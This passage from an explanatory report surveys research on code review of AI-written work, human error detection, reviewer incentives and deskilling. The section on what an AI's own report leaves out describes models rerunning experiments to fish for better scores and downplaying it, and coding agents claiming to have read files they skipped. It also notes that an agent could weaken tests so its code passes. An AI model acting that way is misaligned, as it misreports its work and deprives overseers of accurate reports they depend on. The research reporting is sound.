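These figures are consistent with a bottleneck before the merge, but they don't show that human reviewers cause it. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, points out that a run of the automated process is neither a release nor a finished feature. An agent that tests its work after every small edit can trigger many feature-branch runs for a single change. If pull requests have also grown by half, as Faros found, fewer main-branch runs could deliver more code than before. About three in ten main-branch runs were failing in 2025, so some of the delay came from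 repairing broken code, which would take time even if a reviewer were immediately available for every change. CircleCI concludes that validation is the bottleneck, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells validation.

Developers themselves are more positive. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 people for its 2025 report. In Google's summary of the results, *How are developers using AI?* (2025), more than 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 59% saw a positive effect on the quality of their code. According to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*, the same survey also linked AI adoption to less stable delivery, with more failed changes and more rework. Both results can be true, because a developer can find that AI improves the code they are working on while the team as a whole ships more changes and more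 of them fail.

DORA and Faros disagree about which teams are affected. DORA concluded that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practices offer some protection. Faros found the same deterioration in teams with strong and weak practices, and argues that surveys miss problems that appear months later. METR's finding that developers can misjudge whether AI has sped them up gives some support to that criticism of surveys. But Faros measured only its own customers, and its before-and-after comparison is too crude to rule out that good practices offer some protection.

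### Which changes nobody reviewed

In Faros' 2026 data, 31% more pull requests were merged without review by either a person or an AI agent. The company calls this its most urgent finding on code quality before merging, but gives no starting level. If 10% of changes had gone unreviewed before, and the figure refers to the share of changes, the new share would be about 13%. If it refers to the number of changes, the new share would be only about 11.3%, because total merges also grew by 16%.

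*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in open-source GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% had visible human involvement in the review.

The researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though a maintainer may have read it and approved it silently. They also did not separate accepted changes from rejected ones, so the 61% is not the share of agent code that entered a program unread.

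The choice of projects affects the headline figure even more. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's, and the share with visible human participation was about 30% for both. Subtracting these repositories from the total leaves roughly 24,000 agent-written pull requests, 74% of which had no recorded review. Most of the headline figure therefore comes from projects that contributed no human-written changes to the comparison. Many of these may be one-person projects, with nobody else to review changes, but the study does not identify them.

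Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged changes. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes in their sample had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. Even in the early months, unreviewed merges were concentrated in a minority of projects, and the median project's rate was close to zero for both agent-written and human-written changes. This is the best evidence that growing output does not inevitably lead teams to stop reviewing.

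However, the improvement partly reflects how the study defines review. It counts a change as reviewed if any person took part in the discussion, including the developer who gave the agent the task. Averaged across projects over the whole period, that developer was the only human involved in 40% of agent-written changes. Someone else took part in only 25%, compared with 48% of human-written changes.

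Whether this amounts to less independent review depends on whether the agent or the developer counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who started it counts as an independent reviewer, and 66% of agent-written changes had one. If the agent is a tool, the developer was checking their own work. Treating the agent as a tool is closer to how firms assign responsibility. It also fits the reason for asking a colleague to review the code, since a developer who misunderstood the task will probably misjudge the result in the same way. Still, a developer who did not write the code may notice mistakes more easily than one who did.

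Projects seem to choose what to leave unreviewed. Among those that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of their refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes varied only between 8% and 14%. The researchers interpret this as projects skipping review where they see less risk. That is plausible, but a change to a test is not always safe. If an agent weakens a test so that its own code passes, the next reviewer will see a passing test that is only weak evidence that the code works.

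No study here shows that the unreviewed changes were harmless. Kraishan found that agents' code was less likely than people's to contain a "security smell", a pattern such as a password written directly into the code (odds ratio 0.63). This offers some reassurance, but only indirectly, because the finding applies to all agent-written changes in the sample, reviewed or not, and does not cover faults that leave no such pattern. Hobby projects cannot explain the rise that Faros reports, because its data come from teams at companies.

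### Reviews that get less attention

Shallower reviews are the hardest of the three effects to measure. Faros found that comments per pull request rose by 25% while pull requests became 51% larger, so comments per line fell by about 17%. Human comments per line may have fallen further, because the count includes comments by AI reviewers, which tend to write a lot. But fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean that reviewers read less, especially if the code has improved.

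In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, half of agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. In the mixed repositories that Duma and colleagues examined, 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Counting these instructions as review would overstate how much people scrutinise agents' work.

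Agarwal and colleagues studied how pressure affects reviewers. They used a language model to sort and label 3,100 blog posts and online discussions, then built a theory from the results by hand. Practitioners said that a heavy load makes reviews shallower because reviewers hurry, and because they tire of the job and care less. One writer said that an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review in a sprint, a work period of typically two weeks, is "skimming, not reading". Polished code also makes reviews shallower because it looks safe.

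The theory also includes a feedback loop that is missing from the simple inequality. When reviewers skim, the team understands its own code less well and later changes take longer to judge, so cutting L today may raise it in six months. The researchers present all this as a theory to test. Their material comes from people who chose to write about code review, including vendors, and AI may have written some of it.

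Stronger evidence that time affects judgement comes from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion changes more than the time allowance, and reviewing patents differs from reviewing code. But the result matches the inequality's prediction for an institution that keeps V high by reducing L.

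### Patent offices and preprint sites

Institutions that accept work from the public have less control over V than companies whose own developers produce the work. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but one month's figures cannot show how much of it AI caused. If examiners were already working near their limit and the extra applications each needed the usual amount of work, every such month would add about 1.7 months of work to the queue.

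Scientific publishing has a similar problem. Across more than two million preprints, or papers posted before peer review, researchers who started using language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. In 2025 the computer-science section of the preprint site arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, and in 2026 the site limited each person to two submissions a month. Conference reviewers also appear to have become less attentive. About one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

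*Flow-by-Flow* uses the inequality to work out how long such institutions can keep up by adding reviewers. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity doesn't otherwise grow, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years.

The calculation holds only if growth continues at that rate and reviewers don't become faster at a similar pace. If capacity also grows by 30% a year, perhaps because AI makes each reviewer more productive, an institution that starts within its limit stays within it. The paper's argument also covers only fields where anyone can submit work and no mechanical check can settle whether it is correct. A software firm is better placed because it can test much of its code automatically and ask its developers to open fewer pull requests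 when the queue gets too long.

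## How often do reviewers catch AI's mistakes?

Reviewers can miss mistakes even when they have enough time. To measure how often this happens, researchers give people AI work containing errors the researchers have already identified. In recent experiments, people caught 82% of one kind of error, but caught and fixed only 8% of another. The difference depended largely on what people had to know, or think to test, to see the error.

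### Which errors people notice

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a claim such as that a company's emissions in one category were 533 tonnes in 2020, and had to accept the claim or flag it as wrong. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models make with such tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong claim.

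Workers caught 82% of errors in the digits, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules about which figures count, although every screen listed those rules. The claim about one table was correct, but confirming it required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

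People can find wrong digits by comparing two numbers, and software can easily do the same. If a firm automates this check, most of the errors left for its reviewers may be the kind that people caught 31% of the time.

The experiment also tested what happens when objecting takes more work. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged a claim. They flagged fewer claims than the other half, so they accepted more wrong ones but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference in a fuller statistical model. Whether the typing requirement did harm depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Where missed errors do serious harm, Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the claims and others supply the corrections.

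Every group in this experiment worked with the AI's claims, so the 31% may reflect how hard the rules were for people with no training in emissions accounting, as well as any tendency to trust the AI.

### The same wrong grade from a person or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates the effect of trust in AI by keeping the error the same and changing only its supposed source. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw one student exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. The suggested grade was either too harsh, because the student had four answers right and deserved 8, or too lenient, because the student had one right and deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

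When the suggested grade was harsh, teachers' final grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if they believed a colleague had suggested it and 1.58 points if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, compared with about 14% before adjustment. When the suggested grade was lenient, the average distance was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 points with the AI label, which is not a significant difference.

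Both groups made errors that were larger than the effect of the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade. On average, teachers left about half of that error uncorrected in the harsh version and more than 60% in the lenient one, even though they had a list showing which answers were right. They probably left some of it deliberately. A teacher may think that 2 out of 10 would discourage a weak student, and several wrote that they consider illness or family circumstances when grading.

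The researchers suggest that teachers took strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. This explanation is uncertain because teachers rated the AI's ability only after choosing a grade, and in both versions they rated it below the human colleague's, though the difference was smaller in the harsh version.

The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect on teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science or felt less confident with technology. Some of the estimates overlap, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall effect.

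In the emissions experiment, workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate than enthusiasts, but they also raised more false alarms. Four of the seven scored claims were wrong, so people who objected often would score well even if they were no better at telling correct claims from wrong ones. If only one claim in a hundred were wrong, most of their objections would be false alarms.

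A warning may make reviewers more alert. In an experiment with about 200 people, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of those who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing that an AI makes some errors is much easier than catching a particular one. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says a general warning isn't enough and that people need to learn how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The team is developing a course on this for teachers.

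### Why confident programmers missed silent defects

Someone supervising an agent usually has no suggested answer to compare with the right one, and must decide what to test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python direct a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed every supplied test. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

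The reviewers usually noticed the faults that made tests fail. They caught and fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. The researchers traced what happened in the other 43.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
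| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One task shows why general checks failed. The program had to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored both refunds and cancelled charges. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the mistake. A participant who entered a $40 charge and a $40 refund would have seen a balance of $40 instead of zero, but thinking of that test required considering what this particular program might get wrong.

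Participants did extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most of those who missed a defect had made some effort. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a catch. One participant said of the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The extra evidence participants gathered could not distinguish a good program from a bad one, because a program that mishandles refunds can still pass a test, look tidy and give a sensible result on the supplied example.

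A firm that judges reviewers by how busy they look may also reward the wrong people. Participants who caught a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

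More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often delegate to AI do not necessarily become better at checking its work.

Feedback may help too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks produced evidence of the defect, and participants interpreted that evidence correctly more often. Their average confidence barely changed. Practice, rather than feedback, may account for some of the improvement.

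Participants seemed to pay more attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence that the effect fades is weak. If the pattern holds, people reviewing an agent that usually succeeds will soon go back to trusting it after each of its rare visible failures.

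### What an AI's own report leaves out

Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests. This can help if they understand what the tests cover, but when the agent describes its work, it can leave out what a reviewer needs to know.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a better way to train AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared their results with a human-designed method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

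Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also explained in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on.

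Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the problem for a reviewer is the same in each case. The write-ups contained no outright falsehoods, so checking each sentence would not have revealed it. The researchers had to look at which runs the models had made, and they concluded that a person would need to check all of the research carefully. Such checking takes up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

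Agents also overstate how much they have done in more ordinary tasks. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents and compared each final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agent skipped some files. In about four out of five of those incomplete runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with such overclaims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

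Like people, agents seem to have trouble with errors that look plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made agents' tools malfunction. The agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Wang and colleagues also had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who can search the record may therefore find evidence that the agents disregarded.

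### The contracting paradox

If checking takes effort, a firm might pay reviewers for the errors they find. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have a theoretical model of why motivating reviewers this way gets harder as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose checking an item takes effort that a reviewer values at $2, and raises the chance of catching any error in it by 80 percentage points. If 10% of items are wrong, checking adds an 8% chance of a catch. The reward for each catch must be at least $2 / 0.08 = $25, or the reviewer gains more by approving everything. If only 1% of items are wrong, checking adds a 0.8% chance and the reward must be at least $250.

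If a reviewer who doesn't check catches nothing, the firm pays an average of $2 per item with either reward, because it pays the larger one less often. The cost rises much more steeply if the firm pays for correct final work, because it then also pays for every item the AI got right without help.

| Share of AI items that are wrong | Chance the final item is right without a check | Chance with a check | Smallest reward that makes checking worthwhile | Average cost per item if the firm pays for catches | Average cost per item if it pays for correct items |
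|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% | $25 | $2 | $24.50 |
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% | $250 | $2 | $249.50 |

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The reviewer chooses an effort level e, which costs c(e), and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If the AI has made an error, the reviewer catches it with probability q(e). Let p be the AI's error rate and b the bonus for a correct item. A little more effort raises the expected bonus by b × p × q′(e) and costs c′(e), where the primes denote rates of change. The reviewer stops adding effort when the two are equal, so the firm has to offer

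b = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

to obtain effort e. As p approaches zero, b grows without limit. The paper proves that the cost of keeping up any given level of effort also grows without limit if pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the work. It credits Bastani and Cachon with showing that the cost can rise quickly under certain payment schemes.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a sensible manager in Bastani and Cachon's model may delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The manager may make any of these choices even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best results.

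The model also suggests that AI is easier to supervise when it is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than when its errors could appear anywhere. If 1% of all items are wrong but every error falls within an identifiable tenth of them, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. Reviewers can then check just those items, and the necessary reward falls from $250 to $25. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show where the errors fall. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

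How serious the paradox is depends on what firms can pay for. Rewarding reviewers for each error they catch avoids the runaway cost, but somebody has to confirm that the errors are real, and reviewers have a reason to report trivial faults. They may also wait a long time between rewards, because at a 1% error rate they would find one error in about 125 items. A firm could instead fine reviewers for missed errors, but the fine would have to be as large as the reward. Many reviewers also check carefully out of professional pride or fear of blame, which lowers the payment they need. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when errors are rare. This is plausible, but the model doesn't prove it.

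Experiments have not settled the matter. The emissions study offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. But the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence on average, on top of basic pay of £1.95. Most of the scored claims were also wrong, whereas the paradox concerns reviewers who rarely find mistakes.

### How a better AI can lead to more missed errors

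A more accurate AI can lead to more missed errors if it also produces more work, even when reviewers stay just as careful. Suppose a firm's AI produces 1,000 items a month, of which 5% are wrong, and reviewers catch 31% of the errors. They catch about 15 of the 50 errors and miss about 35. The firm then adopts an AI that gets only 1% of items wrong, but its staff use it to produce 8,000 items a month. At the same catch rate, reviewers catch about 25 of the 80 errors and miss about 55.

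The 31% catch rate comes from the emissions experiment and applied only to errors that required an understanding of the rules. It would be far too low for simple digit errors. But at any constant catch rate, missed errors rise by 60%, because the total number of errors rises by 60%. If reviewers catch 80%, for example, missed errors go from 10 to 16. To miss no more errors than before, the reviewers in the original example would have to raise their catch rate from 31% to 57%. If their catch rate stayed at 31%, the AI's error rate would have to fall to 0.625%, an eighth of the original rate, to offset eight times the output.

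The firm's customers may still be better off, because the chance that any one item contains a missed error falls from about 3.5% to 0.7%. The total number of missed errors matters more to someone responsible for all 8,000 items, or when one missed error can harm everybody, as a security hole in shared software can.

With less time for each item, the catch rate would probably fall as well. At 20%, the reviewers would miss 64 errors.

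### How closely experiments resemble expert review

These experiments differ from ordinary work in ways that could make reviewers look better or worse than they are. Errors were far more common than they would be with a good AI. More than half of the scored emissions claims were wrong, every teacher saw a wrong grade, and four of the six programming tasks contained a fault. People who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. One programmer who had failed a task in the first round suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly in the second. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate how often people would catch an error when almost everything is right. Bainbridge's point about the limits of human watchfulness supports this.

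On the other hand, participants may have checked less carefully than they would at work, because mistakes in an experiment harm nobody. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. Participants also worked alone on unfamiliar programs, whereas a reviewer at a firm may know the code, its customers and its past failures, and a colleague may review the same change. The participants had directed the agent themselves, so their results are most relevant to developers who check their own agents' work. A colleague seeing the change for the first time might catch more mistakes or fewer.

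Expertise also helps reviewers catch mistakes. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that automation bias is dangerous but "somewhat bounded" among experts, because a doctor can usually tell when a recommendation makes no clinical sense and a pilot can compare instruments. The coding results fit this view, since the advanced programmers did best, but even they failed to fix 43% of the silent defects, even though the programs were short. The Greek teachers were also experts at grading, but their task measured how willing they were to change a grade more than how well they could find a hidden mistake.

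Experts' knowledge may not fully protect them from an AI's mistakes, and they may do worse with a faulty AI than they would alone. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that wrong AI predictions tended to make experts perform worse across several safety-critical fields.

Evidence is missing on how often experienced people catch errors when checking real work in their own field over months, with errors as rare as those current AI makes. Such a study is difficult because nobody knows how many natural errors the reviewers missed. A firm can estimate its own catch rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the items for review.

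Even people who know both the subject and AI can miss AI's mistakes. Fortune (2026) describes the case of Maxim Topaz, who leads a team at Columbia University that develops AI for healthcare. Topaz routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of scientific papers. One of the tools inserted a reference to a source that did not exist, and he submitted the paper without noticing. A few weeks later, the journal asked about the reference.

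## Does using AI erode the skills that supervision needs?

Skilled people catch more of an AI's mistakes, as Dissanayake and colleagues found in their coding experiment. If working with AI makes people less skilled, or stops newcomers from becoming skilled, it also weakens the supervision that firms rely on.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines people as deskilled if they make worse decisions without AI than they would have made had they never used it. This is a stricter test than whether people do worse without AI than with it, since taking away any useful tool makes people do worse. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a history of using AI, so a study needs a comparison group to estimate how people would decide without that history. The best-known study of deskilling among experienced workers had no such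 group.

### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists who regularly used AI software during colonoscopies performed when it was off. Four Polish centres installed the software in late 2021, and after that the date of the examination determined whether it was on. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

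In the three months before the AI software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the patients were otherwise similar, the doctors were missing about one in five of the cases they would previously have found.

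However, the centres also became busier. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those done both with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried as a result, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them.

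Chance may also explain part of the fall. The rate fell by 12 points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%, but by only about one and four points at the two centres where it started at around 22%. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI.

Detection was also low when doctors used AI. In the second period, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas or because the doctors had become less attentive whether or not they were using AI, and the figure alone doesn't establish which.

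Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were so rare in the study that their average number could have risen or fallen by about half without the researchers being able to tell. This weakens a further objection from critics, who point out that the observed average did not fall and argue that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) endorses the objection.

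Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a decline in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". This consistency makes it less likely that the decline came from one or two doctors performing poorly over the winter, but it does not rule out a cause that affected every centre at once, such as the suspension of screening.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. To rule out unrelated trends, they also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time, but that argument applies equally to skill loss from AI. Three months seems long enough to get used to AI's help, but too short to lose skills built over 27 years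 of practice.

### What the follow-up studies found

Two later publications found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, which gave the researchers 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. In the examinations without AI, detection improved over time among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI was introduced. It did not change significantly among doctors who had started below 25%.

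Three years of extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill, and the overall detection rate may not be the best measure. A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that the Japanese doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. If so, the harm comes from distraction while the AI is running. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed despite the matching.

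*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

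| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, three of the six experienced doctors had lower rates than at the start, and the other three had higher rates.

This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, with an average of 17 months between their first and third phases. They might have improved more without AI, but the study had no group of doctors who never used it for comparison.

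The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. In Poland, the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian researchers tested doctors after they had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off once people stop using it. The experienced doctors they tested also gained no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have depended on it. A firm whose reviewers use AI for most of their work but occasionally work without it is closer to the Polish case.

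### Experienced lawyers who improved

Reviewing a contract or a program takes broader judgement than finding a polyp on a screen, which is a narrow visual skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human ability, describes a trial that is closer to this kind of work. David Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms an AI drafting assistant. After three months, the lawyers had to mark up a draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using AI did better than seniors who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, although AI had improved their drafting more than the seniors' while they had it.

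According to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, seniors who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not when both groups worked without it. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average senior who had used AI would have outscored about two-thirds of the seniors who had not. Under the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, independent raters would grade the work without knowing who had used AI.

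This trial is some of the most relevant evidence for supervision, because marking up a draft is a form of review. It suggests that experts can become better reviewers by working with AI, perhaps because they already know enough to learn from its good drafts and criticise its bad ones. But the trial covered one profession for three months, and the lawyers were still drafting patents themselves with an AI assistant. Neither it nor the colonoscopy studies followed experienced people who hand whole tasks to agents for a year or more, and Bainbridge's argument implies that skills would decay most under those conditions.

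### Learning an unfamiliar tool with AI

Using AI may also keep people from learning a new skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a set of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Only four had less than four years of coding experience, so the trial is better evidence of how working programmers learn a new tool than of how trainees learn the trade.

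The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks with Trio. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's main concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

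The AI group scored about 50% on average and the group without AI about 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone with AI finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code, though the researchers had not originally planned this breakdown and each type had only a few questions. Shen and Tamkin think the participants without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so participants had to work out how it behaved before they could go on. This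 fits the accounts of some Anthropic staff, who missed what they used to learn while hunting for bugs.

The result is worrying for supervision because reviewers need to recognise faulty code and work out why it fails. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in one of its fellowship programmes. The company had no commercial reason to want this result.

### Six ways of using the assistant

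The average of 50% hides a wide range. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
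| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations or worked on the concepts scored far higher than those who left the thinking to the AI. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, which suggests that effort helps only if it goes into understanding. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code were slowest and learned least.

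The trial randomly assigned access to AI but not the way people used it, so it can't show that anyone who asks for explanations will learn as much as someone without AI. A programmer who already understands related ideas can ask a good conceptual question, while one who doesn't may have little choice but to ask for the answer. The first would probably score higher on the quiz anyway.

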